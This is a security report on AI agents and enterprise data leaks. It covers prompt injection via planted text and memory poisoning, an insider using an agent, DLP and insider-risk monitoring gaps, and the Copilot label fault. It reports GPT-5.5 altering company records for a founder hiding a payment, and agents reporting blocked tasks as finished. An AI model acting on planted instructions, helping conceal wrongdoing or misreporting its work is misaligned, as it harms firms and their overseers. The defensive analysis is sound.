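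Matsuoka adds that a dormant instruction can also sit in an agent's memory, a plug-in or a settings file, where replacing the model would not remove it. He himself is concerned with a larger disaster, in which one trigger makes many agents destroy data at once. Experiments have produced each part of that scenario separately, but he found no public case of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026.

### Stolen connections and Salesloft Drift

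In August 2025, thieves took data from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for those connections. The thieves stole the tokens, without tricking Drift's model.

Google's threat intelligence group reported that the thieves used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy data from Salesforce databases. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. They also used stolen tokens to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August, and Google later said that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found that its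 stolen data included the text of customers' support requests and 104 of its own access tokens, all of which it replaced.

Anyone with a token could request the data directly from Salesforce, so only the first of Willison's conditions mattered. A model that resisted every planted instruction would have made no difference. Better employee passwords would not have helped either, because a token stands for a sign-in that has already happened, and the requests appeared to come from an application that the customer had approved.

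A company's losses depended largely on what it had let Drift access. If Tarn's agents used a similar outside service, a stolen token for Ruth's agent would expose all 12,000 customer records. If Tarn restricted her to her own 60 customers, the thief would get only those 60 records. A service that held tokens for all forty account managers would still be an attractive target, and one that served hundreds of firms would be even more attractive. Each firm can limit what its tokens give access to, but it has to rely on the supplier to keep them safe.

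### Employees who steal with an agent's help

Someone who already works at Tarn doesn't need any of these attacks. Suppose Owen, another account manager, has secretly accepted a job with a competitor. He wants to take a list of his customers, with their prices, contract end dates and complaints.

An agent is useful to Owen because most of the complaints and many of the prices are in his mailbox. If everything he wanted were in the customer database, he could probably export it himself, and an agent would add little. Reading all 30,000 messages would take him weeks, but an agent could search them during his lunch break. He would end up with a few pages instead of thousands of files. Those pages might not match any document that Tarn has marked as confidential, which is one reason alarms may not go off.

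Owen can read the list on his screen, print it or photograph it, so blocking the agent from sending data out would stop an outsider but not him. Willison's conditions assume that the user is the victim. When the user is the thief, the agent gives private data to someone who is allowed to see it, and that person steals it afterwards.

The model might refuse to help, a safeguard that a spreadsheet lacks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud. But Owen has no reason to mention his new job, and an honest account manager preparing to hand over to a colleague would ask for the same summary. Even obvious dishonesty does not guarantee a refusal. GPT-5.5 altered company records for a founder who was hiding a suspicious payment.

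Owen could also attack his colleagues' agents. The contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study knew things that an outsider would have to discover, such as which tools an agent used. Owen already knows this because his own agent is the same. He can put planted text in a shared folder, where no email filter will examine it. He also knows which model the agents use and the names of the people whose agents will read the text, which gives him a modest advantage. In Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, a planted message that correctly named both the user and the model succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for one that named neither.

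If Tarn's agents shared a memory, Owen might not need a document. The *Systematic Survey* cites an experiment in which attackers who could only ask an agent questions inserted false entries into its memory with 98.2% success. Owen would still need further steps to steal data. But an entry could stay in the memory after he left and Tarn closed his account, and it might influence the agent of a colleague with access to files he could never open.

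Using an agent has one disadvantage for Owen. Someone who pages through old emails leaves only a record of opened messages, which looks much like ordinary work. But Owen told his agent in plain words what he was looking for, and the host saved his request in its conversation record. If Tarn keeps those records and Owen cannot delete them, an investigator may find better evidence of what he wanted than most thieves leave. He could still claim that he was preparing a handover, or that the agent had acted on something it read.

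## Do agents add risk or inherit it?

Owen could copy out his customer list without an agent, though it would take him weeks longer. The stranger who plants instructions in an email needs the agent, because Ruth is unlikely to read a hidden command and carry it out. Security specialists disagree about which case is more typical. Some think agents create a new class of risk because of their speed, scale and autonomy. Others think agents mainly expose faults organisations already had, such as folders open to everyone. If the second group is right, a firm should spend money on fixing permissions before it buys anything made for AI.

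TechRadar published both views in October 2026. Cooke (2026) argued in *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security* that autonomy introduces new risks. Two days later, Adenike Cosgrove of Proofpoint argued in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) that agents only amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* makes a fuller case that agents add new risk. Agents chain actions, pass work to other agents and run continuously, so they can fail in ways that access controls alone cannot contain. For example, a research agent might read a malicious web page and pass the page's instructions to a trusted financial agent, which then discloses information. This can happen even if neither agent has excessive permissions.

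On the other side, Centric Consulting describes how access controls weaken over time. Firms copy permissions from one employee to the next, people change jobs without losing their old access, and nobody reviews files that were meant to be shared only temporarily. Tarn's forgotten folder of redundancy plans fits this account.

Proofpoint has taken both sides. In November 2025 it called AI a new class of insider risk, but in Proofpoint (2026), a press release from April, its chief strategy officer Ryan Kalember said the answer "isn't to treat AI as a novel threat category". Proofpoint also quotes another executive, Ravi Ithal, who predicted that autonomous assistants might overtake people as the main source of data leaks by 2026 and warned that they inherit "the same data hygiene issues" firms already have. These statements are compatible, since an existing fault can do more harm once an agent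 inherits it.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count total leaks or leaks per email. Suppose Ruth sends 2,000 emails a year and discloses something she shouldn't in one of every 1,000, which makes two leaks. Her agent sends 10,000 emails and leaks in one of every 2,000, which makes five. The agent leaks half as often per email, but Tarn has two and a half times as many leaks. Cosgrove's word "amplify" allows for such an increase, so a higher total wouldn't prove her wrong.

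A better test is whether correcting permissions stops the leaks. Tarn could correct the permissions in one sales team, leave another team's unchanged, give both teams the same agent and count the leaks. If nearly all of them came from the team with uncorrected permissions, that would suggest the agent inherited the risk. If both teams leaked at similar rates, or if the leaks had causes not found in leaks by employees, that would suggest the agent added risk.

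Laboratory results show that well-managed permissions are not enough to prevent leaks. EchoLeak took only data that the employee was entitled to open, and most of the agents that overshared in privacy tests were using files they needed. But laboratory tests can't show how often such leaks happen in offices, or how they compare with the mistakes people make in the same jobs. Measuring this requires incident counts from real organisations, and most published figures come from surveys that security companies paid for.

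### Proofpoint's surveys

In a survey for Proofpoint's *The 2025 Data Security Landscape Report* (2025), 58% of security professionals blamed careless staff for data losses. CyberEdge, a research firm that works exclusively for security vendors, ran the survey. All 1,000 respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In the previous 12 months, 85% of organisations had lost data, with an average of 11 incidents each.

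Respondents selected every cause that had led to an incident. In its press release, Proofpoint presented their answers as the causes of the "most significant" losses, although the question did not cover how significant each loss was. A firm that had one misaddressed email and one very large theft would have selected both causes. The published results give no figure for agents as a cause.

Respondents could select up to five top data security risks from a list of ten, and 32% selected unsupervised access and other risks from agents. That ranked eighth, below the average of about 37% per risk.

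A different figure for careless staff, 66%, comes from the British version of Proofpoint's release and covers only UK respondents. TechRadar's *Gen AI is becoming a major security worry for all firms* reported both this figure and the British figure for worry about agents, 38%, as though they covered all respondents. Cyber Daily gives the Australian results.

| Cause of data loss | All ten countries | UK | Australia |
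|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careless employees or contractors | 58% | 66% | 57% |
| Compromised users | 42% | 31% | 51% |
| Malicious insiders | 32% | 33% | 40% |

The right figure for the whole survey is 58%. If each country supplied about 100 respondents, the British figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Proofpoint advises readers to treat country results as anecdotal.

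The report's most quoted number, that 1% of users cause 76% of data loss events, comes from Proofpoint's customers' systems between April 2024 and May 2025, not from a survey. At Tarn, 1% would be five people. An agent working through Ruth's login would probably appear in that data as Ruth, so the figure can't separate careless people from careless agents. The same data somewhat support the view that agents inherit risk, because 16% of sensitive files in Microsoft 365 were open to the whole company or to anyone with a public link.

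Proofpoint's *2026 AI and Human Risk Landscape* report covered AI more directly, surveying more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026. Of all respondents, 76% said their organisations were piloting or rolling out autonomous agents, and 42% reported a "suspicious or confirmed" AI-related incident. The headline figure of "half" covers only organisations that already had AI security controls.

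In a newer Proofpoint survey of chief information security officers, 79% ranked human risk as their biggest vulnerability and 78% viewed generative AI as a security risk, according to The Hacker News' *The Sixth Voice of the CISO Data Shows Cyber Risk Has Moved* (2026). Ranking something first is a much stronger answer than agreeing that it is a risk, so the similar percentages don't mean that the officers consider AI as great a risk as people.

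### Worries, loose definitions and unseen leaks

Much of the alarm about agents comes from surveys of how worried people are. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that 92% of security leaders are concerned about agents. If 1,000 security chiefs each believed, correctly, that an agent had a 2% chance of causing a serious leak at their firm next year, all of them could reasonably say they were concerned, yet about 980 would have no such leak. The wording of the question also matters a lot, since only 32% picked agents when Proofpoint limited people to five choices.

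Incident figures are better, but only if everyone defines "incident" the same way. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports that 80% of organisations had at least one "security or AI-related incident", a category that would include an ordinary virus. Informa Connect repeats a separate figure, also 80%, for organisations that have encountered "risky behaviors" from agents, which might mean a serious leak or an attempt that the firm's controls blocked.

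Suppose that in one year a fraudster clones the voice of Tarn's finance director, Dev installs an unapproved agent, and Ruth's agent ignores a planted instruction. Tarn could truthfully report three AI-related incidents, even though no agent had leaked anything.

Definitions are a problem for ordinary data loss too. Proofpoint's customer data show 3,607 misdirected emails a year at an organisation with 5,000 mailboxes. Its survey respondents, many of them presumably at organisations of that size or larger, reported an average of 11 incidents. They evidently left out nearly all the misdirected emails, either because nobody noticed them or nobody thought they mattered.

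Organisations can only report what they notice, and many notice little of what their agents do. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action. A leak is also easy to miss when the agent completes its task, as it did in most of the leaks that Staab and colleagues recorded.

This makes trends hard to interpret. If Tarn's agents cause 100 small leaks every year, and better logging lets the firm notice 20 of them instead of 10, its reported leaks double while its losses stay the same. Proofpoint's 2026 figures may reflect this effect. If the headline describes the 63% of organisations with AI security coverage, about half of them reported an incident, compared with about 28% of the rest. Organisations with controls probably use more AI, and they may also notice more of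 what goes wrong. The controls themselves are unlikely to have caused the extra incidents.

The true number of leaks through agents is probably higher than the number reported. But organisations also miss plenty of human leaks, so underreporting doesn't show that agents leak more than people.

### Cost and breach studies

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by DTEX, is the best-known study of what insiders cost. Researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. All of them had had at least one material insider event, so the study can't show how common such events are. On average, each organisation had 13.8 incidents from negligence, 6.3 from malice and 5.3 from stolen credentials, at a total cost of $19.5 million a year.

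None of the three categories is for agents. If Ruth's agent sent out the wrong price list, Tarn would have to report it as Ruth's negligence or leave it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* nevertheless described the negligence as "driven by shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Ponemon's summary doesn't link the two, and its examples of negligence are unsecured devices, ignored policies and missed software updates.

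The 20% rise in cost over two years is also hard to interpret because Ponemon counts monitoring and software licences as part of the cost of insider risk. Technology makes up 30% of the total. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), organisations raised insider-risk spending from 8.2% of their IT security budgets in 2023 to about 19% in 2025. Some of the increase may therefore be spending on products like DTEX's. The study's finding on agents is a survey of opinion, in which 44% of respondents expected malicious use of agents to increase the risk of data theft.

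IBM's annual breach study, which Ponemon also carries out, comes closer to counting AI failures. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% had a breach that targeted an AI model or application, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share at 21%. In IBM (2025), the share was 13%, and another 8% of organisations didn't know whether they had had such a breach.

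That is a real increase, but it measures attacks on all kinds of AI systems, including chatbots, rather than losses caused by agents. Organisations also had more AI to attack. The share rose by about 60%, while the share of large organisations scaling agents in the McKinsey survey rose by about half in a year. The samples differ too much for a close comparison, but wider use could explain a good part of the rise.

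The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) interprets these as the same problems organisations have had for years, now affecting a new and valuable target. These findings are the best field evidence for the view that agents inherit risk.

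The study also found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure is more popular but much weaker evidence, because judging whether controls help requires the same figure for organisations without an incident. If 92% of those also lacked controls, the result would be no evidence that controls prevent incidents.

IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that criminals used AI, mostly to impersonate people, so the finding has no bearing on Ruth's agent. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* mistakenly gives that figure as the average for all breaches. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million.

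Contrary to most vendors' claims, Verizon's data suggest that harm from insiders is falling. In the *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), misuse of privileges accounts for 3% of breaches, down from 8% two editions earlier, and miscellaneous errors for 8%, down from 25%. Together they fell from 33% to 11%. These are shares, so the number of such breaches could have stayed level if all other breaches had quadrupled. The report also uses data from 2025, before many firms had agents. Still, nothing in it suggests a surge in harm from insiders of any kind.

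### Sensitive data going into AI tools

Shadow AI is now the third most common non-malicious insider action detected, after a fourfold increase in its share, according to a Verizon finding quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). The ranking covers detected actions, not breaches. Regular use of AI at work tripled over the same period, from 15% to 45% of employees, which could account for most of the increase. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) opens by describing the 45% as users of unapproved AI, but the passage quoted from the report itself counts all regular users, "authorized or not".

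Cyberhaven, another data security vendor, records how data moves at its customers, so its figures don't rely on anyone's memory or opinion. Its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) draws on 222 companies and finds that nearly 40% of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data. An earlier Cyberhaven figure, which Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, was 34.8% of the data that workers submitted. The share has grown modestly, if the two editions measured it in the same way, but the amount of data has grown much faster. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the volume going through chat tools even as their adoption levels off.

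Sending sensitive data to an AI tool is not a loss in itself if the employer has a suitable contract with the supplier. Personal accounts are more worrying because the employer has no contract covering them. Cyberhaven estimates that they make up 32.3% of ChatGPT use. But that figure mostly reflects people pasting text into a chat window, a habit that agents may eventually replace.

### How much of the increase anyone has measured

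Researchers have measured increases in the use of AI at work, in the sensitive data staff send to it, and in breaches of AI systems among breached organisations. None of these studies counts the data that agents themselves disclosed or destroyed, so the claimed increase in losses from agents is almost entirely unmeasured. No published count can show whether Ithal was right to predict that AI assistants would overtake people by 2026.

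A useful study would report losses per 1,000 tasks, for agents and for people doing the same work, and record whether the permissions were correct each time. DTEX, Proofpoint and Cyberhaven may already have some of this data, if their software can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

Until someone does that work, there is a good case for fixing permissions first, because it helps whether agents add risk or inherit it. Tarn could close the redundancy folder and restrict Ruth to her own 60 customers this week.

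## Why data loss prevention misses what agents do

Restricting Ruth to her own 60 customers would still leave her agent with prices it could send to the wrong hotel. The usual safeguard is data loss prevention (DLP) software. Neelakrishnan (2026) writes in *Why Your DLP Policies Fall Short* that DLP was designed for an employee at a computer who might move sensitive data somewhere it should not go, by accident or on purpose. Neelakrishnan, who works in data security, thinks this approach fails entirely for agents. The article relies on experience rather than data, but the way DLP works largely supports its claim.

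### How DLP works

DLP software has five main ways of recognising sensitive data:

| Method | What the software looks for | Example at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Text with a known shape | A 16-digit card number |
| Exact match | Values copied from a database | A customer's account number |
| Fingerprint | Passages from a known document | A paragraph of the Bellwether's contract |
| Classifier | Text that resembles examples of a certain kind | Anything that reads like a contract |
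| Sensitivity label | A machine-readable mark on a file or message | A spreadsheet marked "confidential" |

A good pattern also checks whether the value is valid. For example, the last digit of a card number depends on the others, so only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, and the software can ignore the rest. A label instead records how a person or program has already classified the file. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares a label to a stamp, and any protection that comes with it stays with the content.

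DLP applies these methods at particular points. On a laptop, it can watch uploads, printing and copying to a USB stick. Microsoft's DLP software for laptops, for example, can stop someone from pasting card numbers into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the person can override. DLP also inspects web traffic on the office network, messages in the mail system and files that people share in cloud storage.

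Data loss prevention assumes that data keeps a recognisable form, passes through a channel the software watches, and is moved by a person when the software can step in. Agents can break each of these assumptions.

### Why a summary has no fingerprint

To fingerprint a document, DLP software can divide the text into short overlapping sequences of words and store them, usually as numbers from which nobody can easily recover the words. It does the same with an outgoing message and compares the two sets. A common measure of their similarity is:

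**J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|**

A is the set of sequences in the document and B is the set in the message. J is the number of sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ranges from 0, when the sets share no sequences, to 1, when they are identical.

Suppose Tarn's contract contains the sentence "The Bellwether Hotel will receive an eight per cent discount on all kitchen equipment ordered before the end of March next year". Its 22 words make 20 three-word sequences, starting with "The Bellwether Hotel" and "Bellwether Hotel will". An employee copies the sentence into an email and adds "as we agreed on Monday". In another email, an agent writes "Bellwether gets 8% off kitchen orders until 31 March next year". A third email, unrelated to the contract, reads "The trade fair will take place in Leeds in March next year".

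| Message | Sequences in message | Shared with contract | In either text | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employee's copy | 25 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Agent's summary | 9 | 1 | 28 | 0.04 |
| Trade fair email | 10 | 1 | 29 | 0.03 |

The agent's summary reveals the whole discount but scores almost the same as the harmless trade fair email, because the only word sequence either shares with the contract is "March next year". Lowering the threshold enough to catch the summary would therefore also flag a lot of harmless mail.

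J also falls when someone pastes a short passage into a long email, so a product might instead measure the share of the contract's sequences that appear in the message. This would catch the long email, but the summary and the trade fair email would both score 1 in 20.

Exact matching that looks for "Bellwether" and "8%" in the same message would miss an email that reveals the same discount by quoting the hotel $920 for a $1,000 oven.

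A classifier has a better chance because it can respond to meaning as well as wording, but false alarms are a problem. If forty agents each send 10,000 emails a year and one email in 2,000 reveals another hotel's price, Tarn has 200 leaks among 400,000 emails. A classifier that catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other emails would flag 180 leaks and about 4,000 harmless emails, so someone would have to read about 23 flagged emails to find each leak. Raz and colleagues call such classifiers brittle because specialist language can evade them and broad rules produce costly false alarms.

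Even a classifier that never misread an email would face the problem that contextual integrity describes, because whether sharing information is a leak depends on who receives it. A discount can properly be emailed to the Bellwether, but emailing the same discount to a rival hotel would be a leak.

### A tool call between two cloud services

Suppose Ruth asks her agent when the Bellwether's ovens will arrive. The agent's host runs on the AI supplier's servers, the customer database runs on another company's, and the courier has its own connector.

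1. Ruth's browser sends her question to the host. DLP on her laptop can check the question, which contains nothing sensitive.
2. The host asks the database for the Bellwether's record. The request and the reply travel between the two companies' servers without passing through Tarn's network.
3. The model writes a request to the courier's connector. It includes the order number, which the courier needs, and the hotel's credit limit, which it doesn't. The host sends the request.
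4. The courier's connector returns a delivery date, and the host shows Ruth the word "Thursday".

The agent gave the courier the credit limit in a tool call, but only a question and a date passed through Tarn's own equipment. Nobody sent an email, so the mail filter had nothing to check. In tests, agents have often put protected data into tool calls.

Tarn could send every tool call through a gateway that it controls, if the host allowed this. Otherwise, it depends on what the host and the connectors record and block. Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for managing a company's agents. According to Microsoft's guide in June 2026, the service's audit log covered calls from agents to tools and to other agents, but DLP could block only exchanges between agents and people, in Teams chats, stored files and email. An investigator might therefore find the courier's copy later, but DLP would not have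 stopped it.

Audit coverage of agents is growing quickly. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. The service can also list agents built on Salesforce, Amazon and Google platforms, and for some platforms it shows which tools the agents called.

Blocking often takes longer to reach a new channel. FTP, a way of moving files, dates from the 1970s, but *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Information security and compliance, lists monitoring of FTP and SFTP transfers from Windows computers among that autumn's new DLP features.

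### A leak made of permitted steps

DLP can interrupt an employee who is about to send a file, and a warning at that moment may make them think again. With agents there may be no such moment, because a leak can consist of several steps that are each allowed:

| Step | What happens | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ruth's agent makes a table of discounts by account number for a budget meeting | Ruth may read the prices, and the table stays in an internal folder |
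| Tuesday | A colleague's agent replaces the account numbers with hotel names, to make the table easier to read | The colleague may edit the file |
| Wednesday | Another agent gathers papers for the trade fair and puts the table in the fair's folder | Moving files between internal folders is routine |
| Wednesday night | A scheduled job copies the folder to a site that an outside events agency can open | Someone approved the job last year |

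Nobody at Tarn decided to give the agency a list of discounts. A check on the last step could catch the table if it recognised the contents. But the table is less than a week old, so Tarn has no fingerprint of it, and the file may have no label. According to Microsoft's guide, content created by agents in Agent 365 does not inherit labels from its sources. Software that scores behaviour might detect the unusual sequence, though agents cause problems for that method too.

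A DLP block may not affect an agent the way a warning affects a person. According to the same guide, the agent is unaware of the block, so its owner has to monitor the policy and understand how it affects later steps. An agent whose email was blocked might still report the task as finished.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A DLP rule can stop Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the EchoLeak case, from using items with a particular sensitivity label. In early 2026 that exclusion failed for some emails. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's customer notice CW1226324, dated 3 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels, so Copilot Chat could summarise them.

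Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, almost two weeks before the notice. On 10 February, Microsoft said a fix was rolling out. The Office365ITPros author had not noticed the fault until a reader mentioned it, although the notice listed his organisation as affected. After the fix reached him, he sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

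Microsoft told the BBC that users had written the emails themselves and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the folders presumably held whole threads, including other people's messages. Microsoft also said that users saw only what they were already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts this but calls it beside the point, because the rules were meant to keep the content from the AI.

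The fault showed people their own mail, so it was probably not a data loss in itself. But it put labelled text into the context window, and that text could end up in a summary that somebody then forwarded.

The affected customers had set their rules correctly. The control was outside the model, where Nadella wants controls to be, but an ordinary coding error still disabled it. Customers had no independent check that would have shown the control had stopped working. A firm can build a simple check by putting a labelled test email in every mail folder and regularly asking Copilot about it. Office365ITPros notes that Microsoft could easily have tested Sent Items too.

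### DLP for prompts and responses

One response to these gaps is to apply DLP to conversations with the AI. Microsoft's documentation describes three kinds of rule for Copilot. The first blocks Copilot from answering prompts that contain sensitive data, such as card numbers. The second lets it answer such prompts but not use them in web searches. The third excludes labelled files and emails from its answers. By November 2026, these rules also applied to Cowork, a version of Copilot that carries out long tasks across several applications.

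Such rules would stop Dev from typing a customer's card number into Copilot, but they leave a good deal out:

- They check the text that someone types but not files uploaded with it. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a later post on Information security and compliance, reports that this was still true on 1 December, and that linked files also went unchecked.
- The label rule does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's two file stores.
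- An excluded file can still appear among an answer's citations. A title such as "Redundancies at the Leeds warehouse" would reveal the main point.
- The supported conditions cover prompts and labelled items, and none of them checks the wording of Copilot's answer.

Microsoft plans to close some of these gaps. It has announced a preview of scanning for uploaded and linked files, and DLP for agents that run on employees' own computers. Most of the features it announced that month are due to enter preview in January 2027. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) also gives January 2027 for a control that would keep out of Cowork's answers any item that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, even if it has no label.

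Customers also have to switch the protection on. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" while no rule excludes it from Copilot. Blocking labelled files requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences or an add-on. A default policy checks prompts for sensitive data, but according to Microsoft's *Learn about the default data loss prevention policy*, it starts in simulation mode, where it only logs what it finds.

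Coverage of agents is even patchier. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that DLP covers agents built in Copilot Studio but not those in Security Copilot. Existing policies usually apply to a new employee who joins a group, but they don't apply to a new agent until someone adds it. Tarn could reduce this risk by putting all forty agents in one security group and naming that group in each policy, but someone would still have to add each new agent to the group.

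Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, shows that a product can support labels and still leak data. Microsoft says that DLP cannot stop the agent from summarising labelled files. The agent checks whether the person who asked may see the content, but not whether everyone else in the channel may. Microsoft warns that person about the risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

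Microsoft does not seem to have published figures on how many leaks these rules stop. Bertram suggests that a firm save Copilot's answer to a prompt before switching a rule on, then compare it with the answer to the same prompt afterwards. This test shows whether the rule works on a known file, but not how often an agent would leak something the firm hadn't thought to test.

A firmer option for a few very sensitive files is encryption that lets people read the text but not copy it. Copilot then cannot process the files, even in places that DLP rules do not cover, but employees cannot copy from them either.

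### Labels that pass to new files

A summary that defeats fingerprinting can still be recognisable if it inherits a label from its source. Microsoft says that when someone uses Cowork to create a Word document, a presentation or an email from labelled material, the new item gets the source's label. If there are several sources, it gets the highest-priority label, which is usually the strictest. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since 1 July 2026, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot also take the highest label found in the data used. In his demonstration, a report about an invented acquisition was labelled "Highly Confidential" although he never opened the label menu.

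If the contract were labelled, any document containing the agent's sentence about the Bellwether's discount would also be labelled, however low its fingerprint score. A DLP rule in the mail system could then stop the document from being emailed outside Tarn.

But inheritance fails if the source has no label. A label on a whole Teams channel or SharePoint site also doesn't pass to the messages or files inside it. Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams chats, and it usually ignores labels on data that comes through connectors from outside Microsoft's systems. If Tarn keeps its customer records in another company's database, a summary of them would probably have no label. Users can also replace an inherited label, and they can remove it unless their employer makes labels mandatory.

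Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* adds that labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses. If Ruth reads an answer on her screen and types its main point into an email, the label does not carry over to the email.

Inheritance can also label too many files. Suppose 2% of Tarn's files are highly confidential and an agent draws on 12 files for each report. If it picked the files at random, about 22% of its reports would include at least one highly confidential source and inherit the label. That share would keep rising as later reports drew on earlier ones. Kusenberg observes that the label reflects where the data came from, not a fresh judgement of the content. Staff who see "Highly Confidential" on harmless documents will soon stop taking it seriously.

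Most public evidence on label inheritance comes from Microsoft's own descriptions and from demonstrations like Kusenberg's, which used synthetic data. A useful study would count how many agent-made files get the right label, including files that should have a lower label than their sources.

### Tracing where data came from

Data lineage software keeps a history of each piece of data instead of relying on a mark. For example, it records that someone exported a customer list, pasted part of it into a spreadsheet and uploaded the spreadsheet to a website. It can then treat the upload as a leak of customer data even if the spreadsheet looks harmless. In the trade fair case, the history would help trace the table on the agency's site back to Tarn's prices.

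Lineage is harder to trace through a model. When the agent wrote the email to the Bellwether in the earlier example, its context window held twelve messages, two files and a customer record, and nobody can be sure which of these 15 items influenced a given sentence. If the software counts all of them as sources, almost everything the agent writes counts as derived from confidential data. Counting only the items whose words reappear would miss reworded material, as fingerprinting does. Information-flow control takes the more cautious approach of counting every item, and it enforces this by letting data go only to permitted destinations.

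The history also has to be complete. Neelakrishnan warns that after data has passed through three or four agents, it becomes very hard to establish what each one opened and sent. The log may also list a service account instead of the person who made the request. There are gaps even within a single company's products. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log does not record when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript, so a trade secret mentioned in a meeting could turn up in a document with no recorded source.

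Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how accurately lineage tools follow data through agents. Until someone does, these tools are more useful for investigating leaks than for blocking them automatically.

### Planted markers

A firm can also plant data solely to reveal a leak. Raz and colleagues tested a version aimed at documents that employees or criminals upload to AI services. Their software hides an identifier in the text of a file, and a filter at the AI company looks for it before the model processes the file. In real documents, the software makes changes that readers can't see, such as replacing ordinary spaces with similar characters or swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. It can also generate decoy documents in which the choice of words encodes the identifier.

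Unlike the other replies, this one includes measurements. The filter recovered the identifier every time after either ordinary handling or routine clean-up of the text. When the researchers altered the text to destroy the marker, decoys that combined both techniques still worked 97% of the time. Badly combined techniques interfered with each other, and recovery fell to zero. The filter produced no false positives because it verifies each identifier cryptographically instead of judging what the text is about. In a simulated ransomware attack that relied on an outside model, the filter blocked the marked files before the attack encrypted anything.

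This would catch Dev uploading a marked contract to his unapproved agent only if that agent's supplier had agreed to run the filter. It would be less useful for Tarn's approved agents, which send documents to a supplier all day as part of their work. Decoys depend on honest staff having no reason to open them, but an agent that searches 50,000 files for one request could retrieve a decoy and set off a false alarm. If an agent summarised a marked contract before sending it, the identifier would probably disappear along with the original wording.

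A cheaper marker is a false customer record with an email address that only Tarn monitors. If anyone writes to that address, somebody has taken the list. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 records are false. A thief who copies 3,000 records at random has about a 97% chance of including at least one false record, but one who copies 60 has about a 6% chance. Such markers can reveal a bulk theft like the one through Drift if the thief uses the addresses, but they would almost never reveal that an agent had put one hotel's discount in another hotel's email.

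## Why insider-risk monitoring misreads agents

Insider-risk software looks for behaviour that is unusual for the person moving data, whereas DLP software inspects the data in transit. That should help with someone like Owen, whose few pages of notes match no marked document but whose conduct in his last weeks at Tarn may still look odd. Insider-risk software works less well when an agent does the searching, because its baseline for normal behaviour comes mostly from people.

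### How the software scores a person

Microsoft sells insider-risk software as part of Purview, its set of data-security tools. The software counts activities called indicators, such as downloading files or emailing attachments to outsiders. Microsoft's guide to these indicators explains that a policy scores nobody until a triggering event occurs. Owen's resignation could be one. Microsoft's guide to policy templates gives others, including a poor performance review, a change in job level and threatening messages. After the trigger, the software can compare Owen's activity with several standards:

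- **Fixed thresholds.** In Microsoft's example, 10 events a day in SharePoint have a low impact on the score, 20 a medium impact and 30 a high one.
- **His own baseline.** The score rises if he does more than he usually does in a day.
- **His peers.** The software adds up 30 days of activity that could take data out of the firm, then compares the total with the norm for the firm or for people with similar jobs. An account manager who emails customers all day looks unusual beside warehouse staff but normal beside other account managers.

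The score also depends on Owen himself. A previous policy violation raises it, and a senior position or unusually frequent contact with sensitive files can raise it too.

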